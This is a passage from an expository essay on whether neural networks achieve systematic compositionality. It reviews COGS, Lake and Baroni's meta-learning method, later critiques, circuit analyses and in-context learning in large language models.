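SCAN covers a tiny part of English and has no real sentences. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) is a harder test in which a network translates a sentence into a formula that represents who did what to whom. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula represents an eating event, with a hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten.

The training set has 24,155 examples with deliberate gaps, and the test fills them in 21 ways. Eighteen put a familiar word into a familiar structure where it didn't appear in training. For example, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in training, and the test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog". The other three require a new structure. For example, training includes sentences like "Noah ate the cake on the plate" but none like "The cake on the table burned", where the longer phrase is the subject. Another test uses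 clauses nested three to twelve deep, after training on no more than two levels.

Networks got 96 to 99 per cent of ordinary new sentences right, but only 16 to 35 per cent of the sentences that filled gaps in the training data. Scores on the three structural cases were at or near zero. A transformer with five times as many weights did no better. Training on a hundred examples of each new word instead of one raised scores considerably, but only on the cases that tested words rather than sentence structure.

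Some of this failure may come from the notation. *ReCOGS* (2023) argues that incidental details of how the formulas are written have a large effect on scores. Kim and Linzen had anticipated one such problem, that deeper sentences need labels that never appear in training. But they found that only 0.5 per cent of the errors on nested sentences were wrong labels in an otherwise correct formula. In about 90 per cent, the network stopped too soon.

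Training also matters. The transformer scored 35 per cent overall in 2020, which implies about 41 per cent on the word cases, since it got almost none of the others right. By 2023 an ordinary transformer that trained for longer got about 94 per cent of the word cases right. So the problem of putting known words in new places in COGS had largely gone away before anyone applied a special method, but "jump" and new structures were still problems.

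### A new language in every episode

Lake and Baroni suggested in 2017 that learning to learn might help. A network trained on many small languages with similar rules might learn what the languages have in common. Their 2023 method, meta-learning for compositionality (MLC), is a version of this idea.

A program starts each episode by generating a random grammar, which assigns colours to four words and makes three others functions. For each function, the program sets whether it takes one argument or two, whether an argument can be a phrase or only a single colour word, and the order of the output. Suppose "lug" takes the word before it and the phrase after it, and outputs the phrase, the word, the phrase again and then the word twice. If "tufa" means PURPLE and "dax" means RED, then "tufa lug dax" means RED PURPLE RED PURPLE PURPLE.

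The network never receives the grammar. Its input is a query, such as "tufa lug dax", followed by up to 14 study examples from the same language, all joined into one long string. It has to produce the right row of colours, and training adjusts the weights to reduce

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log p(y_t | earlier colours, query, study examples)

where y_t is the t-th symbol of the correct answer, T is the number of symbols, and p is the probability the network gives to that symbol. A symbol to which it gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one to which it gives 0.99 adds only 0.01.

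In the next episode, "tufa" may mean GREEN or stand for a function, so storing its meaning in the weights would be useless. The network benefits instead from learning a general method for working out the words' meanings from the examples and combining them. The weights stay frozen during the test, so the network can learn about a new language only in context.

The network is small by current standards, with about 1.4 million weights. Lake and Baroni trained it on 100,000 episodes, going through the full set 50 times. They kept the language from the human experiment out of training, including any version with the words and colours swapped.

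They also added a copying task to the basic scheme, in which each study example came back as a query and the network had to find the match in its input and repeat the answer. They report that this was important for training to succeed. Their second addition was to replace about 20 per cent of the correct targets with the kinds of errors people make, either one colour per word or an answer in which a function's two arguments might be swapped.

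### How well it matched people

The best of ten training runs produced a network that got all ten instructions right when it gave its most probable answer. When it picked answers at random according to their probabilities, it was right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent for people. For answers longer than any in the study examples, the network was right 77.8 per cent of the time and people 72.5 per cent. In an average run, the network's most probable answers were right 92.9 per cent of the time.

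The network's mistakes were less like people's. Using one colour per word accounted for 56.3 per cent of its errors and 24.4 per cent of people's, while keeping the colours in the order of the words was more common among people. Roughly the same instructions were difficult for both, with a correlation of 0.79, though there were only ten instructions.

Comparing networks trained in different ways shows where the match with people's answers comes from. These figures are the log-likelihoods of those answers, as in the earlier comparison of models, so a value closer to zero means a better fit.

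| Training | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Copying study examples only | −1,586.4 |
| The 14 study examples, in the ordinary way | −1,264.7 |
| MLC with correct answers only | −496.9 |
| MLC with human-like mistakes added | −358.1 |

Practice with changing languages makes by far the largest difference. The mistakes in the targets add another 139 points, which brings the network level with the symbolic model that combines the correct rules with people's biases (−357.2). Lake and Baroni say it is natural that the two perform alike, since they put the same kinds of mistake into both. So the network's human-like errors are not evidence that it shares anything with people beyond what they taught it.

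In a further experiment that supports the same point, 22 people learned, for instance, that "dax" means one colour and then guessed the meaning of "zup". They usually avoided giving two words the same meaning, but they relaxed this preference when the examples contradicted it or when many colours were available. Overall they followed it 68.2 per cent of the time. The MLC network trained on both original tasks followed it 98.0 per cent of the time, whatever the circumstances. A network trained on these people's answers matched them closely (68.6 per cent), but it had already seen those answers.

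More impressively, MLC networks could learn new functions. Lake and Baroni built test languages around 26 rules that had never come up in any training episode, and the networks applied these rules correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. The rules were all rearrangements of the usual type, but the networks can't have memorised them.

### Jump again

For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni could not generate endless new grammars, so they reused the existing examples and changed the meanings of some words in each episode. In one episode "walk" might mean JUMP and "jump" might mean LOOK. Words such as "twice" and "around" kept their meanings. At test time every word had its usual meaning, and the input included the example "jump → JUMP".

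| Test | Errors, ordinary transformer | Errors, MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, random selection | 0.00% | 0.02% |
| SCAN, "jump" learned alone | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, "around right" as a new combination | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, "opposite right" as a new combination | 100.00% | 0.06% |
| COGS, ordinary new sentences | 0.12% | 0.34% |
| COGS, familiar words in new places | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The "jump" result is a large improvement, but the scrambling also gave the network evidence it may have lacked in 2017, that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. The researchers chose a set of words and swapped their meanings with one another, which showed the network that the words are interchangeable. In COGS they did this with four classes, including 406 common nouns and 103 proper names. Lake and Baroni reply that a learner could plausibly discover such classes from how words are distributed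 in a language. That is reasonable, and they never told the network which word went with which meaning, but the network did not find the classes by itself.

Scrambling words during practice did not teach the MLC network to handle new structures. It got every answer wrong on SCAN commands that needed longer action sequences and on the three structural cases in COGS. Practice had given it systematicity with words but not productivity.

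This seems to conflict with the network's success on longer answers in the invented language, but there it had practised on answers at least as long. The longest test answers had six colours, compared with four in the study examples, and the training episodes had included answers of up to eight. In SCAN and COGS, swapping words did not make the training answers any longer, so the network had no such practice.

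Lake and Baroni say that meta-learning can help a standard network with test items that are out-of-distribution, meaning different in kind from the study examples, as long as the episode as a whole is in-distribution, meaning that it resembles the episodes the network trained on. If the whole episode is new in kind, meta-learning alone won't help. Meta-learning gives a network something like a prior over languages. A few examples are enough to pick out the right language within the range the network has practised, but outside that range it may be like a learner that gives the right language a prior probability of zero.

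Even within that range, researchers disagree about whether the network composes rules or does something else that usually gives the same answers. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) retests some of the original episodes to find out.

### A circuit for filling slots

A transformer that can handle a new function must be doing something with the examples, and Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), in *Circuit explained*, worked out what. They trained a smaller network on 10,000 episodes of a similar task, on which it reached 94 per cent accuracy, and traced the attention heads responsible. (A transformer layer runs several attention mechanisms side by side, and each is called a head.)

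Suppose the examples show that A is red, B is blue, D is pink and "B S D" gives pink, blue, pink. The question is "A S B". Some heads link each colour in the example's answer to the position of its word in the instruction, which Tang and colleagues call unbinding. Pink comes from D, which is third, and blue comes from B, which is first, so the answer has the pattern third, first, third. Other heads do the opposite for the question, linking each position to a colour. The first is red, for A, and the third is blue, for B. The last step applies the pattern to these colours, which gives blue, red, blue.

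The pattern "third, first, third" is a small schema with places that any colour can fill. Tang and colleagues point out that this resembles symbolic theories of the mind, which also keep a role, such as "the first argument", separate from whatever fills it. The network learned this separation during training, without anyone building it in.

To test this account, they swapped the position information that A and B carry in the question and changed nothing else in the network. If the account is right, the network should now treat blue as first and red as third. The main output head shifted its attention from the correct colour to the swapped one, as predicted, and accuracy fell from 94 to 76 per cent. Shuffling the positions at random did not produce this shift. The drop was only partial because other heads do the same job, and removing any single head makes little difference.

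Interfering with "kiki" alone may not be possible in this network. Tang and colleagues looked for a representation of each function in the network's activity, but simple linear classifiers could not tell the functions apart better than chance. The network seems to store no concept of S that it could use in another episode. Instead, it copies the pattern from the example each time. People presumably do something similar when the examples stay on the screen, as they did in Lake and Baroni's experiment, but a child who has learned to skip does not need to look up an example.

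The circuit is also narrow. If the function symbol moves to the front, so that "A S B" becomes "S A B", performance drops to chance, because the network always treats the second symbol as the function. A larger network with three layers in each half, which learned functions of up to five arguments, had a similar circuit, so the finding doesn't depend on one set of weights. It is not yet known whether large language models use anything like it.

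### Other things to practise

Irie and Lake (2024), in *Neural networks that overcome classic challenges through practice*, generalize from the MLC result. They argue that critics test networks on abilities that training gave the networks no incentive to acquire. Ordinary training does not reward a network for making new combinations, so nothing pushes it towards systematicity. Irie and Lake call this the problem of incentive and practice, and they propose training networks directly on the desired ability.

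Their clearest case is catastrophic forgetting. A network that learns to classify animals and then learns to classify written characters tends to forget how to classify the animals. During the second task it is scored only on characters, so forgetting the animals doesn't hurt its score. In 2023 Irie and colleagues built training episodes that present the two tasks one after the other and then test both. Forgetting now lowers the score, so the network learns to avoid it. They used a transformer with a fixed-size memory, which can't keep all the earlier examples and look them up.

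Irie and Lake see the same principle in the networks that learned to recognise Omniglot characters from one example and, more loosely, in language models that learned to reason in steps from text where people had written out the steps. They note that the language model case isn't really meta-learning, because there is usually no set of study examples.

This approach suits an engineer whose goal is to do well on the test, though a sceptic might call it teaching to the test. Its main difficulty is that someone must understand the ability well enough to generate thousands of exercises in it. Irie and Lake list this as a limitation, and add that a network that has practised one sort of multi-step problem will probably not manage a very different sort. Training larger networks on more varied problems might help, but that is also how large language models are usually trained.

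Lake has also tried the approach on real words. In *Rapid Word Learning Through Meta In-Context Learning* (2025), Wentao Wang, Lake and two colleagues gave language models a few sentences in which a placeholder replaced an unfamiliar word, and trained them to write another sentence using it. They repeated this for many words. Models trained from scratch on about as much speech as a child hears could then learn a new word from a few examples roughly as well as a model trained on vastly more text. Because the exercises come from ordinary sentences, researchers don't have to invent a grammar.

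*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to pictures instead of words. Each puzzle has coloured shapes on a ten-by-ten grid. Within one episode, an object's shape might mean that it rotates, its colour that it moves one square to the right, and the presence of a certain neighbour that it grows to the left. The network gets examples of each change alone and in pairs, and must predict what happens to an object that meets all three conditions. The meanings differ from episode to episode, and the test uses sets of three changes that never occurred together in training.

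A network with 5.7 million weights got 78.26 per cent of the test grids exactly right. The average over four divisions of the data into training and test sets was 86.73 per cent. Three general-purpose language models from 2024 and early 2025 scored under 3 per cent, but those are old models, and the network had trained on this type of puzzle. A more informative comparison is with the 8-billion-weight model that won a 2024 competition on similar puzzles. It scored 0.70 per cent at first and 78.20 per cent after its weights were adjusted on the study examples of each test puzzle, so practice helped this model too, but at test time.

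Mondorf and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure to see what mattered. Without the copying task, the average fell from 86.73 to 69.05 per cent, which supports Lake and Baroni's view that the task is important. Without the examples of single changes, it fell to 75.27 per cent. Without the examples of pairs, it fell to 21.01 per cent and varied widely between divisions of the data. So the network is good at going from two changes to three, but poor at combining three it has only seen separately. People in the car factory usually succeeded at combining steps they had only seen separately. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but a theory of recombination most needs to explain how a learner first combines things it has only seen separately, and the network is weakest at this.

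### Did people practise too?

In *Is human compositionality meta-learned?* (2024), Jacob Russin and colleagues propose that people acquired the ability to recombine concepts in much the same way. Their idea depends on two kinds of learning. Slow learning changes the connections between neurons, or the weights of a network, over a long period. Under the right conditions, it can produce a system that also learns fast, holding a few examples in memory and working from them without changing its connections much. Compositionality would then be a property of the fast learner, and nobody would have to build it into the slow one. Russin and two colleagues also proposed the account of the pirate experiment that relied on in-context learning.

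If they are right, all minds are systematic because everyone has spent years in a world that rewards using new words in new combinations, and has developed a fast learning system that can do it. This would be a new kind of answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's question of why systematicity is universal. A network with a different history need not be systematic, and the SCAN results show that it often isn't. Fodor and Pylyshyn could fairly reply that this makes systematicity depend on experience, and that no one has ever met a speaker whose experience failed to produce it.

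Lake and Baroni are more cautious. MLC is meant to model adults' skills, and they say that optimising over many related grammars is not a plausible account of how children develop. To meet all 100,000 training episodes by her fifth birthday, a child would have to get through about 55 a day, each with its own language, and the network went through the whole set 50 times. Words at home also don't keep changing their meanings, as they do between training episodes. But children regularly meet new words, which they may have to use at once, and Lake and Baroni think that this could serve the same purpose.

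Some evidence suggests that the skill improves with age. Children get better at learning words as they grow, and experience seems to improve their ability to learn from a few examples. Steven Piantadosi and colleagues found that pre-school children, but not infants, seemed to understand what happens when one visual change follows another. Irie and Lake acknowledge that any of these improvements could come from the brain maturing instead of from practice.

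Other findings leave less time for practice. Kim and Linzen cite research in which children as young as 20 months could use a noun in a grammatical role in which they had not heard it. In 2025 Isabelle Dautriche and Emmanuel Chemla reported evidence of compositional abilities in one-year-olds. Infants that young know few words and have rarely had to combine them, so most of their practice would have to come from evolution or from experience other than talking. Irie and Lake count evolution, development and schooling as separate processes that could each provide part of the training. That makes the proposal easier to defend but harder to test, because an ability trained by evolution would look much like one that was built in.

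## Has the trained network learned rules?

In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Lake and Baroni write that they "successfully address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge". Three later papers dispute this, partly over what the network can do and partly over what Fodor and Pylyshyn were asking for.

### Two readings of the challenge

On one reading, Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that a neural network could behave systematically, and showing one that does would answer them. Lake and Baroni read the challenge this way, so they gave people and a network the same instructions and compared their scores. Irie and Lake likewise treat systematicity as a skill that networks lacked because nobody had trained them in it. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports another meta-trained network that could handle combinations of colours and animals missing from its study examples, and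 presents this as progress on Fodor and Pylyshyn's criticism. Griffiths and colleagues, a group that includes Lake, argue that researchers should judge networks by the same empirical standards as people. People follow rules imperfectly, so a network that models them needn't be perfect either.

Goodale and Mascarenhas defend the other reading. Fodor and Pylyshyn had wanted an explanation of why minds are systematic, and a network that happens to behave systematically doesn't provide one. Goodale and Mascarenhas complain that the 2023 paper doesn't show how its training guarantees systematic behaviour, or explain that behaviour where it occurs. Steven Phillips and William Wilson were dissatisfied with the symbolic explanation too, because an extra rule can block some combinations. In 2014 they used category theory, a branch of mathematics, to try to define the symbol systems that must be systematic.

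Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, take a position between these. They say that one systematic network would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would. This seems the fairest test of MLC. It also bears on Russin and colleagues' proposal that people became systematic through practice, which is much weaker if their systematicity depends on the details of the practice.

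### Old rules with new words

Lake and Baroni held back 200 languages from the training set and used them to test their networks during training. Woydt and colleagues compared the two sets, ignoring which word or colour filled each place, so a language in which "fep" doubles a colour counted as the same as one in which "lug" does. For 179 of the 200 test languages, the same combination of three function rules also occurred among the 100,000 training languages. A network could therefore do well by remembering common sets of rules and using the study examples to work out which word goes with which rule.

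They also sampled ten answers to each test question from a network that Lake and Baroni had released. It did worst on a language in which "gazzer" triples what comes before it and "fep" doubles it, answering correctly 41 per cent of the time. Several study examples show what "gazzer" does, but "fep" appears in only one, where a colour word followed by both words gives six circles. Since "gazzer" triples, "fep" must double, but the network often tripled instead.

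The network also grouped words inconsistently. An instruction of the form "A before B twice" could mean doubling B alone or the whole phrase, and the study examples favour the first reading. Some of the network's wrong answers fitted the second reading, but others fitted neither. Woydt and colleagues think such inconsistency is worse than an ordinary mistake, because a learner with the wrong rule will at least apply it every time.

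Drawing answers at random doesn't fully explain the failure, though it makes any network look less consistent, particularly one that learned to imitate human mistakes. A later test by the same research group included a network that Lake and Baroni had trained only on correct answers. Random drawing lowered its overall score slightly, from 95.2 to 92.6 per cent, but the network still did about as badly as the others on the language with "gazzer" and "fep".

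### Changing a word, a colour or a rule

Goodale and Mascarenhas studied this network, which was trained only on correct answers and had answered all ten of the original instructions correctly. They looked for failures within one language, between languages that differ only in their words and colours, and between languages with different rules.

A test within a single language used the 14 study examples from the human experiment and 100 new instructions. Each instruction was tried with every assignment of words to colours. The network always got 51 of the instructions right and always got 25 wrong. For the other 24, whether it was right depended on the assignment.

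One failure was on "wif blicket zup kiki zup fep", where "zup" is the colour word that the study examples show only by itself. Suppose "wif" means GREEN and "zup" means YELLOW. "Blicket" surrounds one colour with another, "fep" triples, and "kiki" swaps the two sides, so the answer is YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW GREEN YELLOW GREEN. The network got this pattern right for 46 per cent of the assignments. Shuffling the order of the study examples, as Lake suggested, raised the figure to 64 per cent.

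Goodale and Mascarenhas point out that the network had succeeded on a very similar instruction in the original test, with "zup" in place of "wif". They compare this to understanding "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Ann". The comparison is a little unfair to the network, because the original question was a weak test of whether it knew how the functions combine. With "zup" in every position, the answer is six yellow circles whether "kiki" applies after "blicket", as it should, or before it, so the network could have answered correctly without that knowledge.

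The colour a word stands for should make no difference to someone who has learned the rules. Yet on the failed pattern, the network was right 16 per cent of the time when "zup" meant yellow and 62 per cent when it meant green. Shuffling the examples narrowed the gap, but accuracy was still lowest for yellow, at 41 per cent.

Goodale and Mascarenhas then changed the number of times "fep" repeats a colour, which had been three. The network could learn any number from two to eight, although it did worse as the number rose. It could not learn to repeat a colour nine times, or to output it only once, so that "dax fep" means RED. It couldn't even copy the study examples that used these two rules. In its training languages, every function had produced between two and eight circles.

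Unlike nine, four lies within that range. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any rules of length four, it could not reliably use such a rule, although it had practised shorter and longer ones. They expect people would fill this gap easily. They didn't test any people, and they say the burden of doing so falls on MLC's defenders.

### Varying one thing at a time

The most thorough tests are in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (November 2026), by Hannah Willkomm, Tim Woydt and colleagues. They distinguish three levels of evidence. Benchmark evidence is a high score on new questions of the same sort as the training questions. Behavioural evidence comes from changing one feature of a rule or an instruction and checking whether the network still applies the rule. Grammar-level evidence would be an explicit grammar,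 recovered from the network's internal activity, that accounts for its answers. Willkomm and colleagues collected the first two.

They trained their own copy of the MLC transformer, and it got 95.2 per cent of new questions right, about the same as the three versions that Lake and Baroni released. They also counted the overlap between the test and training languages again. Of the 200 test languages, 178 used a familiar combination of three function rules, 21 combined familiar rules in a new way, and only one contained a rule of a new form. The questions were also easy. In training, 69 per cent of the instructions were two to four words long, and about three-quarters used at most one function.

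Next, Willkomm and colleagues lengthened the instructions without changing the kinds of rule involved, and kept the answers to eight colours or fewer. The network was right 98.4 per cent of the time on two-word instructions and 64.5 per cent on eight-word instructions, the longest in training. Its accuracy was 16.3 per cent at nine words and below 1 per cent from ten words on. The network could still reproduce nearly all the study examples of up to eight words, so it had not lost access to them. Accuracy also still fell with length when they used the same languages and study examples at every length.

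The network made errors on long instructions even when they contained no functions. When an instruction consisted of eight colour words, some of them repeated, the network only had to list eight colours in order, and it did so correctly 64 per cent of the time. When all eight words were the same, it was correct 98.8 per cent of the time.

The network's accuracy also depended on the length of each part of an instruction. Willkomm and colleagues tested it on seven-word instructions containing a function that, like "kiki", swaps whatever stands on either side of it. Although the rule and the total length stayed the same, the network was right 74 to 78 per cent of the time when one side had a single word and 36 to 51 per cent when both sides had several.

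They then changed the form of the rules. In the table below, "fep" stands for whichever function they changed. Each row shows how often the network copied the study examples of that function and how often it answered new questions correctly.

| Form of the rule | Example | Study examples copied | New questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, one argument | "dax fep" | 100% | 94% |
| Familiar, two arguments | "dax fep wif" | 100% | 95% |
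| Function word first, one argument | "fep dax" | 91% | 45% |
| Function word first, two arguments | "fep dax wif" | 69% | 13% |
| Three arguments | "dax fep wif lug" | 100% | 34% |
| Second argument ignored | "dax fep wif" is RED RED | 100% | 31% |

When the function word came first, the network usually gave one colour for each word, as if "fep" named a colour too. Lake and Baroni had added this human mistake to some of the network's training targets, but the version trained only on correct answers made it just as often. So a network can make at least this humanlike error without being trained on human errors.

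Willkomm and colleagues also tried languages in which every function returns its argument once, which they call a one-reference rule. The transformer got 0 per cent of the new questions right. When an otherwise ordinary language included such a rule, the transformer nearly always gave the colour twice. In training, every function had produced at least two circles.

The network made the opposite error with colour words. In one test, the longer study examples implied that a word such as "dax" meant two colours, BLUE YELLOW, but no example showed "dax" by itself. When the instruction was just "dax", the network gave a single colour every time, even in the 328 of 1,000 languages where it had copied every study example correctly, including those in which "dax" produced two colours.

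The network had no trouble with new rules that paired a familiar pattern with a different kind of function. Willkomm and colleagues took patterns with seven places, such as first, first, second, first, second, second, second, which gives the order in which a rule outputs its two arguments. They picked 19 patterns that training had paired only with other kinds of function. The network was right 95 per cent of the time on these new rules and 96 per cent on comparable familiar ones. This fits Lake and Baroni's result with 26 unpractised rules of the usual kind. Willkomm and colleagues conclude that the network puts new words into patterns like those it has practised, without working out the rules behind them.

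### Right about the parts, wrong about the whole

Their most telling experiment combines two functions. Suppose "kiki" swaps what stands on either side of it and "tufa" joins its two sides in their original order. The study examples show both functions, separately and together, and are enough to establish that "tufa" applies before "kiki". The question is

dax kiki wif tufa lug kiki zup

where the colour words mean RED, GREEN, BLUE and YELLOW in the order they appear. "Wif tufa lug" stays together as GREEN BLUE, and the two "kiki"s reverse the order of the three blocks, so the answer is YELLOW GREEN BLUE RED.

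Willkomm and colleagues also tested the two parts of this question separately. The correct answer to the inner part, "dax kiki wif tufa lug", is GREEN BLUE RED, and the network got questions like it right every time. For the outer part, they replaced the inner part with the words for its correct answer, giving "wif lug dax kiki zup". The network got these questions right 98.8 per cent of the time, but it got none of the 5,000 whole questions right. In about four-fifths of them it reversed all four colours, as if "tufa" were another "kiki". When "kiki" applies first and stands between two "tufa"s, the network got both parts right every time but the whole question right only 2.6 per cent of the time.

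The network trained only on correct answers failed in the same way, so imitating human mistakes was not the cause. The length of the question was not the cause either, since the network was perfect on questions of the same length in which all three functions were "kiki". Those questions are easier, though, because the answer is a complete reversal however the words are grouped. The mixed question requires the learner to keep "wif tufa lug" together while reversing everything around it.

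A person who knew both rules could answer the first part and use the result to answer the second. The network answers each question separately, and MLC's training does not reward it for making its answer to a whole question agree with its answers to the parts.

### How much do the stated limits excuse?

Defenders of the 2023 paper can point out that Lake and Baroni had already limited their claim to in-distribution episodes and set productivity aside as largely separate from systematicity. The network is also small and learned from instructions of at most eight words, so its failures are weak evidence of what larger networks with broader practice could do.

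This covers the collapse at nine words, rules that repeat a colour once or nine times, functions that come first or take three arguments, and functions that ignore an argument. It seems to cover the two-colour "dax" too, since every colour word in training meant exactly one colour, so the network was never trained on this form. Willkomm and colleagues disagree, because the study examples contain everything needed to answer. It also covers the missing rule of length four, although a learner who can't get from three and five to four has a narrow idea of repetition.

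People also fail on long inputs, such as deeply nested sentences. This is usually attributed to limited memory, and Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the same explanation may apply to some of the failures of networks. It may partly explain the gradual decline between two and eight words, since people presumably get worse with length as well, but it doesn't explain what happens after eight. When Willkomm and colleagues supplied the first eight colours of a longer answer, the network stopped there with a probability of at least 0.98, apparently because no answer in training was longer. Goodale and Mascarenhas observe that memory also can't explain the trouble with a function that returns a single circle.

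The decline between two and eight words and the difference between swapping one word and swapping several both fall within the range of the network's training. So does the effect of the colour yellow, because any word could mean any colour in training. The clearest case is the combination of "kiki" and "tufa". Both rules had a familiar form, the question and answer were within the usual lengths, and the network could copy every study example and answer each part on its own. Fodor and Pylyshyn used "systematicity" to mean the ability to combine parts one already understands, and Lake and Baroni claimed that the network has this ability.

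A defender could still reply that questions "within the range" weren't necessarily well practised, since few training questions used three functions. More practice with such questions would probably help. Willkomm and colleagues answer that this would teach the network one more pattern, when the point was to derive the whole from the parts. They have not run the experiment, and they say that training on a wider range of languages would show whether the failure goes away or only moves to longer combinations. They found that doubling the network's width raised its ordinary test score by only 2.1 points, but this doesn't show how a larger network would do on the combined questions.

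It is harder to assess whether the network is human-like, because none of the critics gave their new questions to people. People made mistakes on the original instructions and might also make them on "dax kiki wif tufa lug kiki zup". It would be surprising if they answered both parts of that instruction almost perfectly and never got the whole right. But Willkomm and colleagues accept that their results don't refute the claim that the network makes mistakes where people do.

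Goodale and Mascarenhas object to this defence on principle. They say that Lake and Baroni can't claim to have answered Fodor and Pylyshyn while judging success by how well the network imitates human behaviour, because the challenge was about the system that produces the behaviour. On their reading, the 2023 paper could not have met the challenge with scores alone, even if the imitation had been perfect.

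### Looking for a grammar inside

A network could pass every behavioural test without using rules, so Willkomm and colleagues regard grammar-level evidence as the strongest kind. The closest anyone has come to such evidence in an MLC-style network is the circuit that Tang, Lake and Jazayeri traced. It copies a pattern of positions from one study example, but it handles a single function and cannot combine two.

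Researchers have found more structure in other networks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether a network's internal vectors follow a formula that Paul Smolensky, one of the paper's authors, proposed in 1990:

encoding = W × Σ (f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

Here f_i is a vector for one element, such as a word, and r_i is a vector for its role, such as subject or object. The symbol ⊗ multiplies every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b stretch and shift the result. In a simple example, the letters A, B and C are the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and the roles "first" and "second" are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Then CA is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), or (3, 1), while AC is (1, 3). So the encoding keeps the order of the letters, which a plain sum would lose.

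McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the vectors of seven large language models and of small networks that had learned to manipulate lists. When they replaced the networks' vectors with the formula's, the networks' behaviour hardly changed. They could also edit a vector so that a model treated "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" as "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula also worked for words in roles it had not been fitted on, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence.

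Smolensky agreed with Fodor and Pylyshyn in the 1980s that getting systematicity from a network takes ingenuity, and he designed this formula to achieve it. If ordinary networks learn something like the formula through training, that would begin to give the kind of explanation Goodale and Mascarenhas want, although someone would still have to explain why training leads there. But it would not show that the networks have rules, because a network could keep "wif", "tufa" and "lug" in their proper places and still apply the wrong function to them. The MLC network seems to do roughly this when it treats "tufa" as "kiki".

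## Do large language models combine concepts as people do?

Large language models are thousands of times the size of the MLC network. Griffiths and colleagues, a group that includes Lake, think these models have changed the debate. People combine familiar ideas, produce sentences nobody has said before and learn new things quickly. For decades only symbolic models could do all this convincingly, which was a good reason to believe that the mind runs on symbols. Griffiths and colleagues argue that neural networks can now do it too, if researchers judge the networks by the standard they apply to people. If that is right, researchers can no longer tell from this behaviour whether a symbolic system or a neural network produced it.

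This position is a shift from Lake's earlier view. In 2016 he and his co-authors wrote that a model needed explicit representations of objects and relations to capture all of the mind's compositionality. But on his website he still describes his laboratory's subject as human abilities that "elude the best AI systems", such as learning new concepts from a few cases and producing new combinations of known parts.

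### What is left for symbols to explain

Griffiths and colleagues argue that symbols still have a role, using a distinction from the vision researcher David Marr. Marr called an account of a problem and its ideal solution computational, and an account of the actual process algorithmic. In the case of flight, aerodynamics explains why wings work at all, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how a bird flies. Griffiths and colleagues treat grammar and logic as computational accounts, which describe what a speaker or reasoner is trying to get right. A brain or a network may get it roughly right without containing a grammar.

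People combine concepts only roughly correctly. "All roses are flowers, and some flowers fade quickly, so some roses fade quickly" sounds fine, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since the flowers that fade quickly might all be tulips. People's knowledge of the world interferes with their judgement of such arguments, and language models make the same kind of mistake. A purely symbolic theory needs an extra part to explain these errors, while a network that has learned to behave symbolically might make them without one.

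Several kinds of model provide evidence that networks are compositional and productive. About 67 per cent of the sentences that GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, produces have a syntactic structure that no sentence in its training text shares. Errors such as "the dog are barking" could inflate this figure, because their structures are probably new too, but most of what language models write is grammatical. Later models can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, and image generators can draw a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square.

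Some of this evidence is anecdotal, as Griffiths and colleagues acknowledge. It is also less controlled than Lake and Baroni's experiment, in which they knew that "jump twice" was new to their network. The training text of a commercial model is enormous and usually secret, so outsiders can only say that Shakespearean proofs about primes are probably rare in it.

Griffiths and colleagues also concede that a gap remains. A misspelling, a change of capitals or a different tone can lead a language model to answer a dangerous request unsafely. In this respect the model is more like Fodor and Pylyshyn's phrase-book speaker than like an ordinary person, who would still recognize the danger if the question contained a typing error. Image generators sometimes attach a property to the wrong object. Language models also state falsehoods in grammatical sentences, so they are more reliably productive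 in syntax than in meaning.

Griffiths and colleagues point out that networks behave this way only after training on the products of symbolic systems, such as language, mathematics and computer code. A defender of symbols can reasonably reply that if human minds are symbol systems, the text people write will reflect that, and a network that imitates the text closely enough will reproduce the same patterns without using symbols itself. This would explain where the network's ability came from, but it also means that a system can have the ability without symbols. People's behaviour alone therefore doesn't show that their minds use symbols, and anyone who thinks they do needs other evidence.

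### Learning from the prompt

Griffiths and colleagues attribute language models' speed at picking up new tasks to unplanned meta-learning. In MLC, researchers write a program that generates the episodes. A language model trains mainly to predict the next token, but many documents happen to work like episodes. A chess column explains its notation before using it, and a novel introduces its characters before the main events. A network that uses the earlier text predicts the later text more accurately, so training teaches it to learn from what came before. When a user gives the finished model three worked examples and a question, the task resembles what it practised in training.

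Ordinary training fits a function f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ stands for the weights, and learning a task means changing θ. In-context learning uses

f_θ(x, D)

where D is the set of examples in the prompt. The weights stay the same from one task to the next, and D determines which task the network performs. (Another form of meta-learning does change the weights for every task, but looks for a starting point from which a small change is enough.)

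As in MLC, the weights act like a prior, in this case over tasks. Suppose a prompt lists English words with their translations and begins with "sea → mar", which is correct in both Spanish and Portuguese. If the training text contained nine Spanish lists of this kind for every Portuguese one, an ideal learner would translate "dog" as "perro" with probability 0.9 and "cão" with probability 0.1. Adding "milk → leite" rules out Spanish, where the word is "leche", so the learner should switch to "cão". Two examples are enough because the learner already knows both languages from the training text.

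But this account of in-context learning makes language models harder to study. Willkomm and colleagues could look up what the MLC network had practised. Nobody can list the tasks that a large language model practised, so it is hard to tell whether a correct answer comes from combining concepts or from remembering something similar.

### Looking for fillers and roles

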